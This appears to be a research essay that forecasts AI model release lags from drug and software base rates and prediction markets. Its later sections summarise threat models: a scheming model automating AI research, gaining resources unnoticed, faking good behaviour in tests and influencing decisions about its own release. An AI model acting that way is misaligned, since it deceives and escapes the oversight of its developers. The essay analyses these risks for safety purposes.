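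If the seller can withdraw the product quickly, the harm might be only 4 units instead of 30. Immediate release is then worth 7.2, slightly more than waiting. By this reasoning, developers should wait longer before publishing a model's weights than before opening a service they can suspend. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in 2025 for this reason, but DeepSeek did not delay R1, so developers differ in how much harm they expect or how much importance they give it.

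Carpenter's model also predicts that companies with more products will get quicker approvals, even if their safety records are below average, because the agency is less uncertain about them. This fits an earlier study by Olson, cited by Carpenter, which found that among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, those from companies with more staff, research spending and applications had shorter reviews. The model produces this pattern even when large companies have no influence over the regulator, so if officials cleared OpenAI's models faster than a newcomer's, that alone would not prove favouritism.

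The drug-approval model also predicts that the first drug for a disease will be approved faster than later ones, because organised patients press for it. This prediction fits AI less well, since several of the longest waits were for the first well-known system of its kind, such as GPT-3 and Sora. New kinds of AI models bring new uncertainty, and no group was demanding them with the determination of patients with an untreated disease.

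### Drug launches across countries

Sellers can also delay launches after regulators have finished. Danzon, Wang and Wang (2005), in *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs*, followed 85 new drugs across 25 countries between 1994 and 1998. They measured each delay from the drug's first launch anywhere in the world. Of the 2,125 possible launches, 1,167 (55%) took place. The United States got 73 of the drugs, Germany 66 and the United Kingdom 64, while Portugal got 26 and Japan 13.

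Drugs reached a country sooner if the expected price was higher or the market larger. Many governments negotiate drug prices, and some base theirs on what other countries pay. Traders can also buy a drug where it is cheap and resell it where it is expensive. A low price in Portugal can therefore reduce revenue in Germany, so the maker may prefer to launch late in Portugal or not at all. But delay also uses up time under patent, which is worth more in large markets, so companies hurry more there.

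Danzon and colleagues used the Cox proportional-hazards model and included drugs that had not yet launched. They criticised earlier studies for averaging only completed launches, an error that would also bias estimates of AI release lags. Their hazard ratio for Japan was 0.071 after adjusting for price and market size. At that ratio, when 20% of drugs were still unlaunched in the comparison country, 89% (0.2^0.071) would be unlaunched in Japan.

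The European Union's central procedure authorised 29 of the drugs for sale in every member state at once, so any remaining differences between those countries reflected price and reimbursement. The results for these drugs were similar to those for the full sample, which suggests that price negotiations explained most of the delay, though 29 is a small number.

Drug launches would have been a poor guide to AI releases in Europe. They suggest that about 45% of launches outside the first country would not happen within a few years, but GovAI found that AI companies delayed or withheld only 11% of language model releases in the EU. The main reason drugs don't launch in a country is that companies must first agree a price with its government, which AI companies rarely have to do before selling a subscription. Drug launches still show that an apparent regulatory delay can be a commercial decision.

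### Software that arrived late or never

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies announced before launch between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% were more than three months late. That figure measures slippage, the delay beyond the expected date, whereas the announcement lag also includes the wait the company planned.

Data on late products can still provide a rough estimate of the lag. Since 47% of the products were more than three months late, the median delay was three months or less, though probably not much less, because only 3% of products lie between the median and the three-month mark. An exponential curve fitted to the 47% figure at three months gives a median delay of 84 days. If developers typically promise a model within about a month, adding those 30 days gives an expected median lag of about 114 days.

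In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, more than 30% were cancelled, and 84% missed at least one of their deadline, budget or planned features. The 84% therefore doesn't measure lateness alone. The cancellation rate covers software projects in general, and companies may abandon a project more readily before they have promised anything to the public.

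Software can be late because of honest slippage, where a company believes its date but underestimates the work. It can also be late because of strategic announcement, where the company knows the product is unlikely to arrive as promised, or at all, but gains from having people expect it. Critics call products announced this way vaporware. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* analyses an established company that might face a new rival. The company can announce a product early to build demand, but it may also announce one untruthfully to discourage the rival from developing its own.

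A false announcement works only if people have some reason to believe it. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) treats announcements as "cheap talk", statements that cost nothing to make, and shows that they can still convey some information about a product's quality when companies care about their reputations. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) examined 101 firms that missed product deadlines and found that admitting the delay reduced their market value by 5.25% on average.

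If a delay is honest slippage, the hazard (the chance of release at a given time for a model not yet released) should rise as the remaining work gets done. If the announcement was strategic, the company may have no finished product, so the hazard can stay near zero for years, like that of the models a cure model treats as never released. An analyst cannot tell the two apart from lateness alone and would need evidence of what the company believed when it made the promise.

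If outsiders test a model, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with o3, its announcement is harder to fake than most software announcements from the 1980s. But a real demonstration does not prove that the developer has a product ready, as o3 and Sora show.

Of four AI models that developers promised, Gemini Ultra and GPT-5.6 arrived on time, o3 came about two months late, and Claude 3.5 Opus never appeared. Only Claude 3.5 Opus missed its promised date by more than three months. If the true rate of such misses were the 47% found for software, there would be a 36% chance of seeing at most one in four, so these cases do not show that AI developers are more punctual.

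### What carries over to AI

Deadline effects are the most useful part of the drug approval record. Carpenter and colleagues describe a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. An AI company's launch date can work the same way, because the company may lose customers if a rival launches first. This puts pressure on its staff and outside testers, some of whom have had only a few working days with a model.

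A government deadline would also change how the hazard varies over time. Suppose companies and officials came to treat the 30-day limit on voluntary government access as a target, and out of 100 models, 20 came out in the first 25 days, 60 in the next five and 20 later. A model still waiting on day 25 would then have a 75% chance of release within five days. With a constant hazard that also led to 80 releases by day 30, the chance would be only 24%. These numbers are invented, and the effect would be much weaker if missing the target carried no penalty.

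Deadlines can affect quality as well as timing. In Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, reviewers missed the model's most worrying behaviour, partly because they had so little time. One case cannot establish a pattern like the one in the drug data. Researchers could look for one by comparing later incidents among models launched on a date fixed in advance with those among models whose developers let the date move. They would need to account for the possibility that more difficult models also run closer to their deadlines.

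Clinical trials take too long to be a useful base rate for AI testing. Danzon and colleagues estimate that trials last 5 to 12 years. Researchers must recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them, whereas developers can run many AI tests in hours or days. Only the FDA's review stage is similar enough to use, though the FDA reviews an application for a fixed product, while an AI developer may change the model during testing.

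US law also prohibits using a new drug before approval, outside trials and a few exceptions, whereas an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own coding or research. The developer may therefore benefit from its model throughout the wait, when a drug company would have no sales from its drug. Drug approvals provide no base rate for the internal lag, and they may overstate how eager an AI company is to end a long wait.

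### Turning a reference class into a prior

A prior is an estimate that an analyst makes before looking at the data. One simple way to build it is to add imaginary cases from the reference class to the real AI cases. The exponential curve for the AI record, based on eight releases in 1,568 days of waiting, has a median of 136 days. If the class has a median of m days and the analyst gives it the weight of n cases, the combined estimate is

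Median = (n × m + 8 × 136) / (n + 8)

Statisticians call this a gamma prior on the hazard. It borrows only the median from the class and leaves out the bunching before deadlines.

The weight should reflect how similar the class is to AI, not the size of the original study. The 146 approvals of new drug uses establish the median for that class quite precisely, but they don't show that the lag is as long for AI models as for drugs. A weight of n roughly expresses 95% confidence that the AI median is within a factor of exp(1.96/√n) of the class median. That factor is two for a weight of 8 and four for a weight of 2.

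The table weights three classes differently. It uses the estimate of roughly 114 days from above for software, a median of 183 days for new uses of drugs, and the 12-month target instead of a median for standard reviews of new drugs.

| Weight in cases | AI median assumed to be within a factor of | Combined median, software (114 days) | Combined median, new drug uses (183 days) | Combined median, new drugs (365 days) |
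|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No assumption | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 131 | 145 | 182 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 129 | 152 | 212 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 125 | 159 | 250 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 120 | 170 | 300 |
| 146 | 1.2 | 115 | 181 | 353 |

A weight of 8 nearly doubles the estimate for standard drug reviews, but the choice of weight makes little difference for software and new drug uses because their medians are already close to the AI record. Publishing only the final number would hide the most important assumption behind it.

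A larger weight also makes the estimate look more certain. From the AI record alone, the 95% interval for the median runs from 75 to 315 days. Adding new drug uses with a weight of 4 narrows it to between 92 and 293 days, and a weight of 146 narrows it to between 155 and 213. All the extra precision comes from the assumption that AI models resemble drugs, because the AI data are the same in each case.

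The AI record makes standard drug review a poor choice for this prior. If the true median were 365 days, the chance of eight or more releases in 1,568 days of waiting would be only about 1%. With a median of 183 days, it would be about 25%. The mismatch is probably even worse than it looks, because the list of AI delays favours long ones.

Given the scores at the start, a weight of 4 for software and 2 for new drug uses might be reasonable. Combined with the AI record, these classes give a median of 136 days, the same as before, because one lowers the estimate about as much as the other raises it. The interval becomes 86 to 249 days. Somewhat different weights could also be defensible, but only very large ones would move the median outside the range that the AI record already allows.

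The AI cases may also deserve less weight because most come from OpenAI. If the correlation between releases from the same company is 0.2, the eight releases count as about four independent ones. Giving new drug uses a weight of 4 would then produce a median of about 159 days instead of 152.

These estimates apply only to models that a developer announced but did not release the same day. Neither the drug data nor the software data can be used to estimate the probability of same-day release, because a drug always goes through a review and the software study covered only products that companies announced in advance.

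The same method can estimate the share of delayed models that developers never release. In the AI record, developers never released one of the seven delayed models announced long enough ago to judge, or 14%. Suppose an analyst takes 30% as the cancellation rate from the Standish survey and weights it as four cases. The combined estimate is then (4 × 0.30 + 1) / (4 + 7), or 20%. A weight of ten would raise it to 24%, but that would be hard to justify because most of the projects in the survey were probably never announced publicly.

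## Forecasting the release of a particular model

A base rate describes a typical delayed model. A forecast for one model also has to use the time that model has already waited and what its developer has disclosed. The calculation has seven steps:

1. Fix the resolution rule: which model counts, what counts as release, and which sources settle the question.
2. Choose the clock. For an announced model, it starts at the announcement. For a model that doesn't exist yet, it has to start at an earlier event, such as the beginning of training.
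3. Take a base curve, S(t), from past cases.
4. Condition on the time already waited.
5. Adjust for the developer's stated plans.
6. Allow for cancellation.
7. Repeat the calculation as days pass without news.

### The conditional probability of release

If a model is still unreleased after s days, the probability of release within the next u days is

P(release by s+u, given none by s) = 1 − S(s+u)/S(s)

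On the Kaplan-Meier curve for delayed models, 67% are unreleased at day 100 and 40% at day 180. A model still unreleased at day 100 therefore has a 40% chance of release in the next 80 days (1 − 0.40/0.67). The chance of release by day 180 read straight off the curve is higher, at 60%, because it includes models released in the first 100 days.

If the developer may also cancel the model, the formula becomes

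P(release by s+u, given neither event by s) = [F(s+u) − F(s)] / S(s)

Here F is the cumulative incidence of release, and S(s) is the probability that the developer has neither released nor cancelled the model by day s. In the earlier cancellation example, three of the five invented models were still waiting on day 50, and developers released two of those by day 100, so the formula gives (60% − 20%)/60%, or 67%. The first formula, applied to a Kaplan-Meier curve that censors cancelled models, would give 100%.

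### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that proposed federal rules for frontier AI and disclosed that the company had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. News reports disagreed about whether the delay applied to the model's release or its training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay to the public release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned release in its headline, but the article described a delay to training.

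Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had delayed "the pretraining of our next model" from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

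Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause delayed some launches. In a separate decision, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model.

Two forecasts are therefore possible, one for a model that Anthropic is holding back and one for a model it has not begun to train. Rojas reported on 3 December that the company had given neither a name nor a launch date for its next frontier system (*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). All the probabilities below are illustrative and rest on the stated assumptions.

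### Forecast for a model Anthropic is holding back

Anthropic has not named the model, so the resolution rule defines it by capability. The question resolves when the public first gets access to a Claude model that Anthropic presents as more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. A cheaper model in another line would not count, and neither would access for selected partners.

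The wait is measured from 30 November, which substitutes for an announcement date because Anthropic gave no results for the models it was holding back. By 5 December, the wait had lasted five days. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which could count as an earlier announcement. Starting from the proof would not change the forecast, because the base curve used here has a constant hazard.

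That base curve is the exponential one for delayed models, with a median of 136 days and a hazard of 0.0051 per day. The forecast adds these assumptions:

- The pause was still in force on 5 December, and it covers at least one model newer than Fable 5.2. The launches that slipped could instead have included Fable 5.2 itself.
- Anthropic needs the rest of December to improve its classifiers, so the hazard is zero until 1 January.
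- From then on, the hazard is 1.5 times the base rate. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5.2 in November, and the model it is holding back may already be finished.
- There is a 10% chance that Anthropic stops offering such models to the public before it releases this one.

The last assumption is half the earlier estimate that developers never release 20% of delayed models, because that estimate was for single models and here a successor would also count as the release. The competing event would be a decision to keep frontier models internal. Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating such a decision. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", but added that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

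Each row of the table adds one assumption to the row above it:

| Calculation | By 31 January 2027 | By 31 March | By 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base curve, given no release in the first five days | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| No release before 1 January | 15% | 37% | 60% |
| Hazard of 1.5 times the base rate from 1 January | 21% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% chance that Anthropic stops releasing such models | 21% | 48% | 71% |

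The forecast probability of release is therefore about 21% by the end of January, 48% by the end of March and 71% by the end of June. The date the pause ends matters most for the earlier deadlines. If the classifiers are not ready until 1 March, the three figures fall to 0%, 21% and 58%. The hazard ratio matters at every deadline. The June figure would be 58% with a ratio of 1 and 86% with a ratio of 3.

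If January ends without a release or a change of policy, the chance of release by the end of March falls from 48% to 36%, and the chance by the end of June falls from 71% to 65%. If neither has happened by the end of March, the June figure falls to 48%. News about the classifiers should change the forecast much more than an uneventful month does, because it would show whether the hazard was still zero.

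### Forecast for the model still to be trained

For the delayed training run, the forecast period starts when pretraining begins. Outsiders may learn that date only later, if Anthropic publishes it. There is no published base rate for the time from the start of pretraining to general release, so forecasters have to assume one.

The illustration assumes a median of eight months from the start of pretraining to release, with four months for pretraining and four for post-training, testing and internal use. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after its pretraining ended, but developers now seem to release finished models sooner. A log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.35 on the log scale puts 90% of releases between 135 and 427 days after pretraining starts. The forecast assigns a two-thirds chance that pretraining starts on 15 January and a one-third chance that Anthropic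 extends the delay to 1 March. It again includes a 10% chance that the model is never released to the public.

| Start of pretraining | Released by 31 January 2027 | Released by 31 March | Released by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 0% | Under 1% | 13% |
| 1 March | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Forecast, combining both dates | 0% | Under 1% | 10% |
| 30 November, if there had been no delay | 0% | 2% | 33% |

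The six-week delay, though short relative to an eight-month process, cuts the chance of release by June from 33% to 13%, and a possible extension lowers it to 10%. The real effect is probably smaller. According to Rojas, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research would continue and would make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay".

The pause may also have delayed the next model less than it appears. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, part of the delay would be a normal gap between training runs, and the models already trained might be ready sooner. Another commenter thought a staff member would probably expose a pause that was only for show.

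### How much weight a company's target date deserves

A company knows more than outsiders about the state of its model, but it also has reasons to sound optimistic. Two of the four promised models discussed earlier arrived on time. That suggests even odds, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

One way to use a target date is to mix it with the base curve:

P(release by the target date) = w × 100% + (1 − w) × P(release by that date on the base curve)

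The weight w is the extra confidence that the promise justifies. Suppose that on 31 January Anthropic is still holding back the model but promises to release it by the end of March. The curve alone gives a 36% chance of release by then. If companies keep such promises half the time, w must be about 0.22, since 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.36 is 0.50. Setting the forecast directly at 50% would give the same answer, but the formula shows that the promise adds less than its on-time rate suggests, because some models would have been released by the deadline anyway.

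An announced release date deserves more weight when it is near and specific and the company already has a finished model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on time, and selected customers were already using it when the company promised the release. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, which was only a planned product when the company announced it.

Target dates are more reliable as a lower limit. None of the four models arrived before its promised period, so a forecaster can usually set the hazard close to zero until that period begins. For the same reason, the forecast above assigns no chance to pretraining before January, but a one-third chance that January is too early.

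### The record for GPT-5 and GPT-6

Most public forecasts of GPT-5 and GPT-6 began long before OpenAI announced either model. They therefore had to cover training, naming and product decisions as well as the lag between announcement and release, so the curve for announced models would have been the wrong base rate.

GPT-2 came about 8 months after GPT-1, GPT-3 about 16 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3. Each gap was roughly double the one before, and extrapolating that pattern in late 2023 put GPT-5 at the beginning of 2029. But people betting play money on Manifold gave a 62% chance of GPT-5 before 2025, and forecasters on Metaculus expected an announcement in September 2024.

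OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The extrapolation was more than three years too late, and the Metaculus estimate was 11 months too early. The cruder assumption that GPT-5 would take as long as GPT-4 gave a date of the end of 2025, less than five months too late. One success does not make that assumption reliable, but the doubling assumption had little more evidence behind it, because it was based on only three gaps.

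Forecasts for GPT-5 made close to the event look much better, but they are weak evidence of skill because the model was by then imminent or already out. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) opened on Metaculus the day after GPT-4's release and eventually drew about 1,200 forecasters. Their last estimate was 14 August 2025, a week after the actual date. On a related question, *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (Metaculus, 2025), 393 forecasters ended at about 100%.

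For GPT-6, the forecasters erred in the other direction. exmateriae (2025), in *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?*, opened a Metaculus question two weeks after GPT-5 came out. Snapshots of the site from that autumn give these estimates:

| Approximate date of forecast | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 6 May 2027 | 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 |
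| October 2025 | 16 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 |
| November 2025 | 17 | 27 May 2027 | 27 October 2026 to 16 November 2027 |

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, six to nine months before the medians and 23 days before the earliest of the three lower quartiles. A quarter of outcomes should fall before a well-calibrated forecaster's lower quartile, so one such result is only weak evidence of poor calibration. The snapshots are successive versions of one small group's forecast, so they count as one miss instead of three.

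By August 2026, the question had become how long after its announcement Astra would be released. 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026) reports that twelve days after OpenAI disclosed that it was slowing the release, traders on Polymarket gave Astra a 59% chance of release by 15 September and 72% by the end of the month. In July they had given 78% for the later deadline, so news of the delay had barely changed their forecast. Traders on Myriad, another market, gave a 39% chance of release in the week from 31 August to 6 September, which is when Astra came out.

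### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Its best value is also 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores.

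Forecasters get the best expected Brier and logarithmic scores by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of release is 70%, the expected Brier score for a forecast of p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. A forecast of 100% would raise it to 0.30. The two scores differ most on confident errors. If a release happens after forecasts of 10% and 1%, the Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, but the logarithmic scores are −2.3 and −4.6. A forecast of 0% for a release that happens has a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which is a good reason to avoid forecasts of 0%.

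The August forecasts for Astra can be compared with the exponential base curve. The curve here excludes Astra's lag to avoid hindsight, leaving seven releases in 1,540 days of waiting.

| Forecast on 19 August 2026 | Probability of release | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by 15 September | 59% | 0.17 | −0.53 |
| Base curve, by 15 September | 12% | 0.78 | −2.16 |
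| Polymarket, by 30 September | 72% | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Base curve, by 30 September | 17% | 0.68 | −1.75 |

The traders did much better, presumably because they knew things about OpenAI's plans that a seven-year average of releases leaves out. This is one reason to use a hazard above the base rate for Anthropic. But the evidence comes from only one model, and the two deadlines are not independent tests, since a release by 15 September guarantees a release by 30 September.

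If a scorer counts only forecasts about models that have already been released, forecasters who expect quick releases will look too good, because questions about quick releases resolve first. The simplest remedy is to ask about fixed deadlines, such as whether Anthropic will release the model by 31 January. That question has an answer on that day even if the model is still unreleased.

A forecast that gives a whole curve can also have a provisional score. If the model is released after t days, the forecast scores ln f(t), where f is its probability density. If the model is unreleased after c days, the forecast scores ln S(c), where S(c) is the probability it gave to a lag longer than c days, as in the likelihood for censored data. Suppose two forecasters use exponential curves with medians of 60 and 180 days, and the model is unreleased at day 180. The first forecaster gave this a probability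 of 1/8 and scores −2.08, and the second gave it 1/2 and scores −0.69. All the forecasts must measure time in the same unit, because ln f(t) changes if time is measured in weeks instead of days.

A forecaster who moves to 99% on the morning of a launch shouldn't get the same credit as one who gave 80% a month before. To account for timing, scorers can average the score over every day a question is open or score the forecast at a checkpoint fixed in advance. For the GPT-5 question, Metaculus set one such checkpoint on 16 March 2023, a day after the question opened, when forecasters had almost no information beyond base rates.

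### Names, definitions and the passage of time

A forecaster who is right about the technology can still be wrong because of the model's name. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a product named ChatGPT6?* requires OpenAI to release a product officially named "ChatGPT6" or a close variant by the end of 2027, and 11 traders put the probability at 86%. OpenAI then called its model GPT-6 Astra and offered it inside ChatGPT, which might not satisfy the rule. The Polymarket terms in Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* avoid part of this problem by accepting any recognised successor to GPT-5, though they exclude names like GPT-5.5.

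The definition of release can matter even more. The same terms exclude private access, whereas Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"* requires only an official announcement and commercial access for "at least some users". For Astra, the two definitions give release dates about a day apart. For a model like Mythos Preview, the access partners got in April 2026 could meet the looser definition, while the model might never meet the stricter one. Mills reported that some people in the industry want companies to keep their best models internal and sell access through products for science, mathematics and business. That would make disputes over whether a model has been released more common.

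Events before release can be just as vague. On 10 October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported odds on a pause, which could mean several things. Anthropic later disclosed that it had put off a training run due to start in November while continuing smaller-scale research. The wording of the contract determines whether that counts as a pause in training and whether it began in October.

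Forecasters can also easily forget to lower their estimates as a deadline approaches. With a constant hazard, a 14% chance of release within three months should fall to about 10% after one month without a release and 5% after two. It should fall more slowly only if there is reason to think the hazard is rising. Traders on Manifold did lower their estimate of the chance that GPT-6 would be released before 1 June 2026, from 14% when the market had 72 traders to 9% when it had 81. OpenAI did not release GPT-6 before the deadline.

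## What longer and shorter lags imply about internal deployment risk

Anyone worried about internal deployment needs to know how many unreleased models a developer uses at once, how far ahead of public models they are, and how much work they do. The internal lag affects all three. The results below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

### The number of unreleased models in use

In the long run, the average number of unreleased models in use equals the rate at which a developer starts using new models multiplied by their mean internal lag. This is Little's law, from queueing theory, and it holds however the lags are distributed. A developer that starts using six new models a year, each 105 days before release, has an average of 6 × 105/365, or about 1.7, unreleased models in use.

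Models the developer never releases also count for as long as staff use them. Suppose one model in five stays internal and staff use it for two years. The mean time in purely internal use becomes 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 730, or 230 days, and the average number of models in such use rises to 3.8. Unreleased models account for over 60% of that average.

The formula can also be used to estimate the mean lag. If a developer disclosed that it had three unreleased models in internal use and started using six new ones a year, outsiders could infer a mean lag of about six months without knowing any model's dates.

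### The size of the internal-public gap

If progress is steady, the capability gap between internal and public models equals the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. One measure of that speed is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, a rise of 8.2 points in 259 days, or 11.6 points a year. The trend for leading models since April 2024 is faster, at about 15 points a year.

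After Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, the public waited 105 days for a model of roughly the same general ability. That lag corresponds to a gap of 3.3 points at the slower speed and 4.3 at the faster one. GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 points more than GPT-5.1, so the public was roughly one such update behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, about twice as large, between the best closed and open-weight models in the first five months of 2026.

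These figures are rough because the uncertainty range around each model's score is about ten points wide. A new model can also be a bigger step than the trend suggests. During the wait, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 0.9 points more than Opus 4.6. And a general index may not show the ability that matters most. Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity, the reason Anthropic held it back, could have been much larger than its overall lead.

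If progress speeds up, the gap widens even when the lag stays the same:

| Speed of progress (points a year) | Gap with a 42-day lag | Gap with a 105-day lag | Lag that gives the same gap as 105 days in the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 105 days |
| 15 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 81 days |
| 30 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 41 days |
| 60 | 6.9 | 17.3 | 20 days |

If a developer's models improved about five times as fast, it would have to release them within three weeks to keep the public from falling further behind. A stable or slightly shorter lag therefore does not prove that the capability gap between internal and public models is stable.

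Progress may already be faster than in the first two rows. Epoch AI's data end in May 2026, and Amodei wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. Epoch AI also warns that leading developers do not always release their most capable models, so progress inside the companies could be faster than the public progress its index measures.

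### The amount of internal use

Exposure is time multiplied by intensity of use, so if intensity is the number of AI agents at work, exposure can be measured in agent-hours. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 agents around the clock for the 30 days before release, and another runs 50 agents for 105 days. The first developer's exposure is 720,000 agent-hours and the second's is 126,000. If serious incidents happen at random, once per million agent-hours on average, the chance of at least one is 51% for the first developer and 12% for the second, even though the first developer's lag is less than a third as long.

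The incident rate depends on what the agents are allowed to do and who monitors them. An agent that can edit the next model's training code could do far more damage in an hour than one that summarises meetings.

Exposure before release also depends on when staff use the model. If their use doubles every month during a four-month wait, the last month accounts for 8/15, or 53%, of the exposure. Releasing the model a month early would cut the lag by a quarter and the exposure before release by more than half. Outsiders could then examine the model sooner, but the developer would still use it just as heavily in the fourth month, so the risk from internal use would remain.

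### Loss of control and hidden power

Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios in which ungoverned internal deployment could cause great harm. In one, a company loses control of its AI. The company uses a model to automate AI research without realising that the model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developer did not intend). It may even use the model in place of human safety researchers, so that the model helps decide whether its successors are safe. Research work would also give the model access to resources that it could use for its own ends without anyone noticing.

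In the other scenario, the AI may do exactly what the company wants. Its models speed up the research that produces better models, and the company pulls far ahead of everyone else while outsiders see only its older products. It could then gather enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

Stix and colleagues expect commercial incentives to push companies to cut back on public releases. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the first company to automate their work can keep extending its lead. That company then has a reason to release less, because public releases would help its competitors.

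Exposure, especially in AI research, matters most for loss of control, while the gap matters most for hidden power. A company that kept a model unreleased for a year but hardly used it would run little risk of losing control of it. The risk could be large at a company whose model did most of its research for six weeks before release, even though such a short lag might look reassuring.

Most of the report's recommendations concern internal use, not the release date. It advises companies to test for scheming before staff use a model, limit who can use it and for what, and set up a board to oversee internal deployment. It also recommends telling selected government agencies what internal systems can do and planning with governments for emergencies. The 2025 report acknowledges that little was known about how companies used their models internally, so its scenarios are mostly arguments about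 what could happen.

### The argument against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding a model back from the public may increase the danger unless the company also slows development and internal use. The post was written around the end of June 2026 for a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In this argument, AI progress is a loop. A company uses a model internally to build a more capable one, then releases the new model. If the new model is both able and inclined to take over, it does. If not, the company uses it to build the next model, and the loop repeats. Although the catastrophe happens after a public release, safety checks at that point may come too late, because the internal model that did the research will already have shaped its successor's goals. By then, the successor may also be able to fake good behaviour in tests or influence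 the decision about its own release, and the company will be under competitive pressure to go ahead.

The group's *AI 2027* scenario follows this pattern. A fictional model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, but humanity does not die out until years later. Public models are months behind, so few people outside the company and the government understand what is happening. The scenario illustrates why the post places the critical moment well before release, but it is not evidence for that view.

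Delaying release also has direct downsides. Society gets less warning of what AI can do, fewer organisations share in its power, and safety researchers outside the company have to work with weaker tools. Giving selected partners access preserves some of the benefits of full release, but according to the post, most are probably lost.

Under the gap formula, if a company adds six weeks to a 105-day lag, the lag becomes 147 days and the gap grows by 40%. To keep the gap at its original size, the company would have to slow its progress by 29%. The government's review of GPT-5.6 added at most 13 days to the lag, which at recent speeds widens the gap by about half an index point. The argument against withholding a model is therefore much stronger for holds of months than for brief ones.

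The author holds the view tentatively and discusses several objections:

- **Misuse.** Criminals and terrorists can use a public model, for instance in cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers the effect over one to five years unclear and the longer-term effect probably harmful. It judges the catastrophic risk from models like Mythos Preview to be low and thinks Anthropic should probably have released that model soon after training it.
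- **Time for defenders.** A large gap could give defenders a lead if they get the model first. The post concedes that this might be the best strategy against misuse, but it would be expensive and require great discipline. If a company later released a much better model all at once, society might be less prepared than after a series of small steps. Defenders also gain nothing from a delay unless someone gives them access. In Commey's illustrative model, sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent model before defenders do.
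- **Help to rival developers.** Competitors can use a public model in their own research or train on its outputs. This speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's lead. The post calls it plausibly the biggest drawback of early release, though blocking requests related to frontier AI research could reduce it.
- **A first step.** Delaying releases might make companies or governments readier to delay internal use later. The post considers this very possible and asks people who support delays for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

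Internal use can also reveal problems before a model reaches the public, an advantage the post mentions only in a footnote. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour this way. Immediate release would have exposed customers to that behaviour, although more people might have noticed it sooner.

Much of the disagreement is about what outsiders would do with earlier access. If public use of a model leads researchers, journalists or governments to change how its developer works, secrecy is harmful. If they would notice little or could change nothing, early release brings more misuse and faster competition without making internal use safer. The answer probably depends on the kind of model. The post suggests that biological misuse favours attackers more than cyber misuse does, but that developers can block dangerous biological requests with less harm to defenders.

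### Whether companies will release models that can do AI research

The lag for the most dangerous models could become indefinite if companies decide not to sell them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and another four used to.

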